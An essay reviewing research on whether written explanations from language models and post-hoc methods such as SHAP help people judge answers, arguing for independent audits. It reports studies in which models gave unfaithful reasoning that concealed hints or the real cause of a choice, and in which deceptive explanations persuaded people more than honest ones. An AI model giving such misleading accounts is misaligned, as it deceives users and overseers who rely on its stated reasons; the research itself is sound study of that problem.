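Written explanations make people accept more of a language model's answers. Most of the additional answers they accept are right, but some are wrong. People have been better at rejecting wrong answers when they also saw arguments against those answers or links to outside sources.

Unlike a credit-scoring model, a language model can write reasons for its own answers on almost any subject and in whatever style the user wants. Sarkar (2024) argues that these texts are not really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced the output. The model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, so it can write fluent justifications for both right and wrong answers.

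A language model's written explanation could be evidence that its answer is correct or an account of how the model reached it, and readers often take it as both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine treated its responses as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached the answer, especially when it gave steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view.

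### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is not strictly a post-hoc explanation, because the model can use it to work out the answer. Researchers often test its faithfulness by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt, such as a note suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025 and, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), found that models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases.

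Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model had not depended on the written steps.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that leading models sometimes give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Someone who saw only one of the answers could find it well reasoned.

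There is also evidence that written reasoning can be faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but also research showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason were much more faithful than other models, though the comparison used only one type of hint.

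The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

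gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raised the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved the predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

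But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone who had read only the first answer could not have known that the stated principle did not govern the choice.

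In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that a model's written explanations helped both people and language models predict how it would answer a follow-up question. When language models made the predictions, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as a chain of thought. They raised accuracy by 32 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 16 for a stronger one, compared with 30 and 15 for the chain of thought.

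A more direct way to find the cause of an output is to change the suspected cause and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this for thousands of unexpected outputs. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return. When they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did. The original names had misled the model because the code did not use the parameters as a maximum and minimum.

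Karvonen and colleagues also warn that tests with planted hints are narrow. They cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on these tests but by only 2 points on more general questions. The low disclosure rates may be just as specific to planted hints, so they don't show how often a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

The reasons a model states seem to carry information about its behaviour, but a reader can't tell which ones are misleading. Even a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, so researchers need to test separately how well people spot wrong answers.

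### Exam problems that people could not check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't check for themselves. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates, who had studied the subjects but could rarely solve problems this hard.

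Each participant judged whether eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Four of them were wrong. Every misjudgement cost the participant 25 cents of a two-dollar bonus. There were five groups of 25 people:

- One group saw only the answers.
- One also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- One saw a summary of the trace by another model, similar to what the leading AI companies show their users.
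- One saw a one-sided explanation. A second model, DeepSeek V3, received the problem and R1's answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

Palod and colleagues define the false-trust rate as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

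false-trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The table gives this rate along with H and F, the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted.

| Shown with the answer | H | F | H − F | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
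| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |

Another table in the paper lists overall accuracy and H (labeled recall). Because half the answers were right, F equals 1 + H − 2 × accuracy. The results differ slightly from those above (with no explanation, for example, H is 60.9% and F is 53.3%), but the pattern is the same.

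Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", which overstates their results. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by about 14, so people became somewhat better at telling the two apart. The false-trust rate was highest when people saw no explanation, although the paper's introduction reports that explanations significantly increased it. They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that improved discrimination, but discrimination, measured as H − F, was just as high with the full reasoning trace.

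Most of these differences could be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 4-point rise in wrong answers accepted runs from −10 to 18 points, and the interval for the 10-point improvement in H − F runs from −9 to 29. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one-sided explanations make people accept more errors than no explanation does, or that they improve discrimination. The published regressions don't establish either effect, because they compare each condition only with the two-sided explanation.

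Two of those comparisons favour the two-sided explanation. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017), and people who saw no explanation made fewer correct judgements (p = 0.032). But simpler comparisons in the same appendix are less certain. The difference in correct judgements between the two-sided explanation and no explanation is 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The regressions adjust for differences between participants and between problems, but it isn't clear why this would make the results so much more precise.

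The false-trust rate also depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment, someone who accepted every answer would have a rate of 50%. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same person would have a rate of 5%, despite missing every error. A low false-trust rate may therefore reflect the system's accuracy more than the person's ability to judge its answers.

### The most helpful explanation came from another model

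After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked the participants who had seen an explanation whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of R1's full reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations came from another model, which had not produced the answers or seen R1's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations are more informative about its behaviour than another model's, but these participants more often found the other model's explanations helpful.

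The reasoning traces may have been useful partly because some of them were confusing. The published percentages imply that participants found the trace unhelpful for 49 of the 100 wrong answers and 38 of the 100 right ones. They accepted 36% of answers with an unhelpful trace and 87% of answers with a helpful one, and their judgments were correct more often when the trace was unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). An unclear trace gave them some warning that the answer might be wrong, which they lose when a second model writes a neat justification for every answer.

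### Arguments for and against

Judging from the percentages, participants accepted the same number of answers, 110 of 192, with two-sided explanations as with none. With the explanations, they accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones, so the explanations did not simply make them more suspicious.

The arguments against an answer were not always good. In one problem, R1 computed an integral correctly. V3's argument against the answer mainly listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but R1 had made none of them. To use the list, a reader had to check for each mistake, which may be easier than solving the problem from scratch but still takes some knowledge of calculus.

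People accepted 6.3 percentage points fewer of the right answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, and 11.1 points fewer of the wrong answers. If those rates held for other systems, one-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements whenever the system was right more than about 64% of the time. Two-sided explanations would still be preferable where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer, as with a drug dose.

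*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* describes an earlier use of two-sided explanations, in fact-checking. The 80 participants checked claims faster with a language model's explanations than with a search engine, and about as accurately, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. The researchers therefore had the model explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. In Bansal and colleagues' older experiment, evidence for both answers made people more doubtful without significantly improving their decisions, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach.

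### Links and contradictions

In a larger experiment after their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw a response from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Everyone saw every type of response, on different questions.

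| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first two differences are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but as in the exam experiment, the increase was larger for right answers. The 4.6-point increase for wrong answers could be due to chance.

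Other results suggest that people were not judging the explanations by their accuracy. When there were no sources, they rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 and the justification for wrong answers at 5.51. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Among those who saw a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask one when there was no explanation, compared with 28% when there was.

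Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did in an experiment with 1,192 participants.

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. Links give readers evidence from outside the model, but people opened one only about a quarter of the time they could, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look better supported without giving readers a way to correct it.

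People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country more than two thirds of South America's population, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with the contradictory answers 70% of the time, which is still high, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. This comparison involves only three questions with contradictions, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

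### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimate how likely the model's answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probability a model gave to its chosen answer. Users don't normally see this figure.

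With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, their confidence differed from the models' accuracy by an average of 26 points for GPT-3.5 and 29 for PaLM 2. The models' internal confidence was off by 10 and 15 points. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimation, because the researchers included an unusually large share of questions the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right, compared with 63% of the full set, so participants who expected its usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions.

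That choice doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a person's estimate was higher for the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

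In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also much less confident when the text began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". The researchers suggest that training may be part of the cause, because developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

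They then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Using only the cases where it did, they found that people rated the right answer higher 65% to 69% of the time. They had chosen the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data, though many other cut-offs also produced an improvement. The result suggests that a short, accurate statement of doubt can improve people's judgement more than a longer argument can.

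But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. The wording helped them recognise when the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know enough about the subjects to find the right answer themselves.

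## Why is an expected decision not proof that trust is deserved?

A decision can match a person's expectations because it is right, because the person and the system make the same mistake, or because the person knows too little to judge it. An expected decision is therefore some evidence that trust is deserved, but not proof. The loan officer who was always wary of 48-month loans saw nothing odd in refusing an applicant who would have repaid. The experiments by Kizilcec and by Sun and colleagues measured how much people trusted a system, not whether satisfied people were right to trust it.

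An audit is a check of a system's decisions against evidence that doesn't depend on what its users expected. A system is auditable if its operator keeps the records that an audit needs and gives auditors access to them. The argument for auditability has five steps:

1. Users mostly notice an error when a decision surprises them.
2. A wrong decision doesn't surprise users who share the error or can't judge the decision.
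3. Few people check a decision that doesn't surprise them.
4. People who wrongly trust such a decision therefore have the same experience as people who rightly trust a correct one.
5. Only a check that doesn't depend on users' expectations can reliably find the error.

### Do people check what they expected?

In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what non-specialists want from explanations, participants were less motivated to read an explanation when the prediction matched their expectations. One said they would "not even waste my time". Some still wanted an explanation, though not necessarily to look for mistakes. One wanted a list of reasons to show anyone who complained that a house price was too high.

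Users who trust a system may check it even less. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) observes that we ask for fewer explanations from people we trust, even when their behaviour puzzles us.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Not counting visits to other AI tools, 82 people consulted websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

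Many people do check a chatbot's answers, at least when the page has a search button and they know researchers are recording their browsing. But whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether someone opened a website (p = 0.92). People who trusted chatbots more checked less, although the researchers measured trust at the end, so checking may also have lowered it.

The third step of the argument is therefore too simple. Some people check nearly everything and others nearly nothing, so neither group checks the wrong answers in particular. Checking every answer amounts to a small audit, but when the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more websites were not significantly more likely to find the right answer. Some of those websites probably repeated the chatbot's mistake, because Yazan and colleagues had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results.

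### Shared errors and errors people can't judge

One of the six questions asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot wrongly answered the Anopheles mosquito, which may sound right to anyone who has heard that mosquitoes are the deadliest animals. The correct answer was an individual tiger, the Champawat tigress. Across the questions, people who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer (p = 0.008). Yazan and colleagues didn't ask for people's own answers beforehand, so it is unclear how many already believed the chatbot's answer.

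An AI's agreement can also strengthen a person's belief. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people held their original belief more firmly after the AI agreed with it in 28.7% of responses. The figure doesn't show how many of those beliefs were false. But when a person and an AI share an error, the person may take the AI's agreement as independent support for it.

Other users have no well-founded expectation to compare with the output. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that only 59% of about 22 participants in a pilot study felt able to verify a solution to a complex problem. On one problem, 88.2% of those who had consulted ChatGPT believed its answer, while 71.4% said they could prove it. The real gap may be smaller, because the study reports a group of 21 for this problem, and no whole number of people out of 21 makes 88.2%.

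A better explanation might seem to be the remedy, but it may take too long to find one. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explaining as a search for an idea that both sides already know and that leads to the thing to be explained. In the simplest version, every idea connects to every other. If the explainer has N ideas and the listener shares K of them, the average number of attempts is

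N ÷ (K + 1)

With 100 ideas, the search takes five attempts on average if the listener shares 19 of them, but 50 if the listener shares only one. Each attempt takes time, and each failure makes it seem less likely that the two have much in common. They may therefore reasonably give up before finding an idea that would have worked, and the listener then has to rely on trust.

The model assumes that the explainer is honest and that the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long, so explanations should fail more often in practice than in the model. According to the model, the people who know least about a subject are the least likely to get an explanation they can use. Truong and colleagues warn that language models can also produce convincing but spurious explanations, which may lead people to trust a system and stop asking for genuine ones.

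### An emotion meter that moved at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, tested whether people would notice if a system's output had nothing to do with their input. Participants wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge rose and fell, and a caption said an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random each time they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight bias that made it slowly climb or sink.

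Twelve people tried the meter. Their median rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many called it accurate as inaccurate. Some of this was probably luck, because a meter that can only move up or down will often match the general mood of a text.

Many participants tested the meter as they wrote. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter go up both times, and reasoned that the algorithm must think family is nice and trust is good. Springer and colleagues had not explained individual readings, so this participant had made up a post-hoc explanation for random movements.

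Participants also excused readings that seemed wrong. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Another thought the text alone deserved a nearly neutral reading, but noted that the week had been emotionally hard, as if the meter had detected feelings that weren't in the text. Springer and colleagues saw similar signs in three participants.

These excuses expose a weakness in the argument's first step, that surprise signals an error. The participants knew their own moods better than anyone, yet when some readings clashed with what they expected, they explained the mismatch away. If this is common, users' experience is an even worse guide to errors than the argument implies.

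The evidence is limited, and Springer and colleagues themselves call the study a small pilot. Four of the 12 people tried early versions that the researchers changed after each test. The study included no working meter for comparison, and a wrong reading had no consequences for anyone.

A test that didn't rely on users' impressions would have exposed the meter in minutes. Anyone could have typed the same text several times and checked whether the readings agreed, without knowing the correct reading. Springer and colleagues recommended short explanations with further detail available, but they didn't think explanations were enough for algorithms that make important decisions, and called for a third-party regulator for those, like the government offices that check weights and measures. Shoppers can't feel whether a scale is slightly off, so an inspector tests it with a known weight.

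### A bias that individual scores didn't show

Errors in real systems usually follow a pattern, which can make them harder to see. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they studied, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It prompted doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

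The researchers compared the health of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. In a simulation that removed this difference, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

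The system did not use race as an input, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

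A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the bias. Patients with the same score differ in many ways, and the bias appears only when someone compares the health of many Black and White patients at the same score. A faithful explanation of a single score might have listed low spending in the previous year, which would have been true and looked reasonable.

Judging by the enrolment figures, doctors seem to have corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with a small correction, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% isn't significant by their own test (p = 0.83). They didn't ask doctors what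 scores they had expected, so we can only infer that the biased scores caused no surprise.

The study also shows that an audit can fail by using the wrong standard. Patients with the same score had similar costs whatever their race. At the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared predictions only with later costs would have found almost no bias. The Society of Actuaries had used the accuracy of cost predictions to evaluate ten widely used algorithms, including this one. Auditors therefore need evidence independent of both the system's own target and users' expectations.

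The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients after the researchers contacted it. Among patients with the same scores, a trial version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients by 84%.

### Counting the errors that nobody questions

Users who rely on surprise to catch errors can miss wrong decisions that they expected. Suppose a lender's system makes 1,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. A loan officer reads them all and sends every surprising one to a reviewer, who always finds the right answer.

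| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprises the officer | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Expected by the officer | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The officer's surprise is useful, since 60% of the surprising decisions are wrong, compared with 10% of the expected ones. An expected decision is therefore 90% likely to be right, compared with 80% for all decisions. But there are four times as many expected decisions as surprising ones, so the expected ones still include 80 of the 200 errors. An officer who knew too little to be surprised by anything would let all 200 through.

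Reviewing more complaints can't help, because the reviewer already sees all of them. Suppose an auditor instead picks 50 of the 800 expected decisions at random. Each has a 90% chance of being right, so the chance of finding at least one error is approximately

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

The exact figure is 99.6%, because the auditor doesn't pick the same decision twice. On average, the sample would contain five errors.

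A sample this small is much more useful for detecting errors than for estimating how many there are. An auditor who found five would estimate an error rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Narrowing this to within three points would take about 260 decisions. A small sample can also miss rare errors. If only eight of the 800 expected decisions were wrong, a sample of 50 would have about a 60% chance of missing them all. And finding five errors doesn't correct the estimated 75 others, unless they have a common cause that the lender can fix.

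Suppose the lender now adds explanations that reassure the officer in half the surprising cases, whether the decision was right or wrong. The officer then questions 40 right decisions and 60 wrong ones, and the number of unquestioned errors rises from 80 to 140. The system's accuracy is still 80%, but the lender could see progress because complaints have halved. The reviewer now finds 60 errors instead of 120, so a manager who counted only those would conclude that accuracy had risen from 88% to 94%.

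But the explanations would not hide errors from the auditor. There are now 900 unquestioned decisions, and a random sample of 50 would contain about eight errors on average.

Better explanations would reassure the officer only about the 80 surprising decisions that were right, saving work without hiding any errors. An explanation could also make an expected decision look suspicious by showing a bad reason for it, as LIME did with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". But this would help only if the officer read explanations for decisions that seemed fine. And when the system and the officer share a mistake, the explanation may repeat it. An officer who distrusts long loans will find a refusal more convincing if the explanation cites the loan's length, just as the doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment preferred models whose explanations agreed with what they knew.

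An auditor who shared the loan officer's distrust of 48-month loans would approve the same wrong refusals, however large the random sample. If the auditor instead missed a random half of the errors, a sample of 50 would still reveal at least one about 92% of the time. The calculation therefore depends on the auditor having access to records with evidence of the right decision.

### Is a good track record enough?

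Some philosophers argue that a reliable AI system deserves trust without explanations. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes several versions of this view. Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that doctors are justified in believing a system's outputs if a reliable process produced them. Alex London argues that medicine often lacks a theory of why treatments work, and that choosing explainable systems over more accurate ones could harm patients. Maya Krishnan argues that researchers can detect discrimination from the pattern of a system's outcomes without knowing how it reasons.

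If these arguments are right, the case for explanations is weaker, but audits matter more. A track record can justify trust only if someone has measured it properly, and users' experience is a biased measure. The lender's reviewer settled every complaint correctly, yet the manager still overestimated the system's accuracy by 8 points, or by 14 once the explanations had reduced the number of complaints.

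Ferrario and Loi suggest that doctors might establish a system's reliability by comparing its diagnoses with the ones they would have made. But shared mistakes would then count as successes, and cases in which the system was right and the doctor wrong would count as failures. The comparison would work only if the doctors also found out which diagnoses were correct.

The health-risk score supports Krishnan's point, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing outcomes, not by reading explanations. But to understand the cause, they needed to know what the system predicted. A good track record can also mislead, as it did here, because the score predicted costs accurately. Durán and Jongsma could reply that reliability, as they define it, requires more than technical accuracy. For example, they would reject a system that infers criminality from faces, however well it did on a test,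 because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality. By the same reasoning, they could reject cost as a measure of health. But someone would still have to ask whether cost was a good measure, and the actuaries' evaluation had not led the industry to stop using it.

A well-measured track record also leaves some individual errors undiscovered. This may be acceptable when the errors are small and scattered, but it is less acceptable when they fall mainly on one group of people, a pattern that an overall accuracy figure would not reveal.

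### If trust means not monitoring

Another objection is that an audit would seem to express distrust if trusting a system means hardly monitoring it, as in Ferrario and Loi's account. They mention the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter controls can endanger it.

The person who trusts a system need not be the one who audits it. Ferrario and Loi compare a well-trained doctor, who has studied a system's typical errors, with a naive enthusiast, who likes its interface or has heard colleagues praise it. Neither checks its outputs, but only the trained doctor has good reasons not to. If both received the same outputs, they could work for months without noticing any difference. Someone who had tested the system could tell them whether their trust was justified, without either of them having to check every case.

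Ferrario and Loi also doubt that explanations can justify a doctor in monitoring an AI system less. An explanation doesn't measure how often the system is right, and reading it carefully is a form of monitoring. They think explanations can instead help patients trust a doctor who uses AI, because a doctor who understands the system's outputs may catch more of its errors. In their example, a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion looks at a heatmap, sees that the system relied on pixels far from the lesion, and rejects its answer.

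In the example, the dermatologist has a reason to open the heatmap because they disagree with the system. If both had reached the same wrong diagnosis, the dermatologist would have had no obvious reason to open it, and the system's explainability would not have made the patient any safer. Ferrario and Loi suggest that society might need new institutions to audit doctors and AI systems together, but they leave open whether such controls would be compatible with high public trust.

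### Trust and scrutiny in one person

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that decision-makers have to think critically about explanations to benefit from them. But to trust a system, in the paper's sense, they have to put questions about its reliability out of their minds. The paper concludes that organisations that want both are asking one person to hold incompatible attitudes, and suggests giving the two roles to different people.

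A person can both trust and distrust a system if the two are defined as separate dimensions, as Visser and colleagues treat them. People can also alternate between them. For example, a loan officer could follow the system all month and then spend a day re-examining randomly selected files.

Even if trust and scrutiny are logically compatible, they may be hard to combine in practice. Buijsman describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks. The better system seems to have made them less careful, which would leave more of its remaining errors undetected.

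This result supports having someone else do the checking, but a separate auditor who finds nothing wrong in sample after sample may also become less careful. A supervisor could test for this by planting known errors among the files, as researchers do in experiments on reliance.

### The outcome-based case for explanations

Buijsman uses the recruiters' results to argue that even reliabilists have reason to want explanations. If good outcomes are what matter, an accurate AI system is not enough, because people can misuse it by ignoring good advice, following bad advice or no longer paying attention. Explanations could help users check outputs, and help people contest a decision or trace the cause of a mistake afterwards.

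In a study Buijsman cites, Nicolas Spatola had participants solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. This suggests that explanations can keep people more alert to unexpected changes. But people may rely less on a chatbot overall without noticing which of its answers are wrong.

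Buijsman concedes that common methods, such as feature weights and counterfactuals, have improved people's decisions little or not at all. People who see these explanations are also no better at predicting what the system will do. Buijsman concludes that the methods don't yet provide real understanding, so the experiments don't show what real understanding would achieve. That is fair, but it means the case for explanations depends largely on methods that don't exist yet. Real understanding would also not be enough to correct a mistake that the user shares with the system. If a system is wrong to penalise long loans, a loan officer who makes the same mistake could understand perfectly what it is doing and approve.

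Applicants can argue against a decision more effectively if they know the reasons for it, and general information about the system doesn't tell them what went wrong in their own case. But people contest decisions they disagree with, so an applicant who expected a refusal, or who finds the stated reasons plausible, may never object.

Buijsman concludes that organisations can use AI systems they can't explain, but should do so in ways that let a person make and explain the final decision independently. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, for instance, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately, so the system's reading didn't influence the radiologist's. If either reading suggested cancer, the patient went for further tests. This protects patients when one reading misses a tumour, but not when both do.

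In another of Buijsman's examples, a health insurer's AI system scores claims, and the company automatically pays those with high scores. An employee evaluates the rest without the AI's help, so a person can always explain a rejection. Buijsman argues that approved claims don't need to be open to challenge in the same way. That may be true for the claimants, who have no reason to complain about being paid. But this also means the insurer would never learn from complaints which claims it had paid by mistake, so it regularly checks the approved claims as well.

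## Can post-hoc explanations supply the evidence for an audit?

Post-hoc explanations can help an auditor decide what to test, but they are weak evidence that a system's decisions are right. An operator can often give several explanations of one decision, none of them false, and choose which one people see. Some of the most serious flaws, such as bias against one group, also show up more clearly in the records of many decisions than in the explanation of one.

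### Several explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender's system estimates the risk of default with a simple sum:

risk (%) = 2 + 0.5 × months + 8 × missed payments + 3 × other debts

An applicant wants a loan over 40 months, has missed one payment and has three other debts. The estimated risk is 39%, and the lender refuses anyone at 25% or more.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows that, for a sum like this, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant asks for 20 months and has 0.5 missed payments and one other debt. The loan's length then contributes 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 10 points.

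Another reasonable method is to measure how much the risk changes when a feature changes by a typical amount, such as one standard deviation (here 10 months, one missed payment or one debt). The lender could also use SHAP but compare the applicant only with other car loan applicants. Suppose those applicants average 36 months, 0.25 missed payments and two other debts.

| Feature | SHAP, compared with all applicants | Effect of a typical change | SHAP, compared with car-loan applicants |
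|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Missed payments | 4 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| Other debts | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |

The arithmetic is correct in every column, yet the missed payment matters least in the first and most in the other two. Anyone can read the whole formula, so the system's complexity doesn't explain the disagreement.

Counterfactual explanations leave the lender just as much choice. The system would have approved this applicant for an 11-month loan, for a 27-month loan if they had no missed payment, or for a 29-month loan if they had no other debts. The lender could truthfully mention any of these and leave out the rest.

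Real systems offer far more explanations to choose from. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit dataset. They also applied four explanation methods to one person's record in an income dataset. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of the 12 features, while a counterfactual method gave the largest weight to the ninth.

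Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four benchmarks in 2022. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the first two columns of the table above is −0.5. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that methods can disagree merely because some features are related, even if the model contains no interactions between them.

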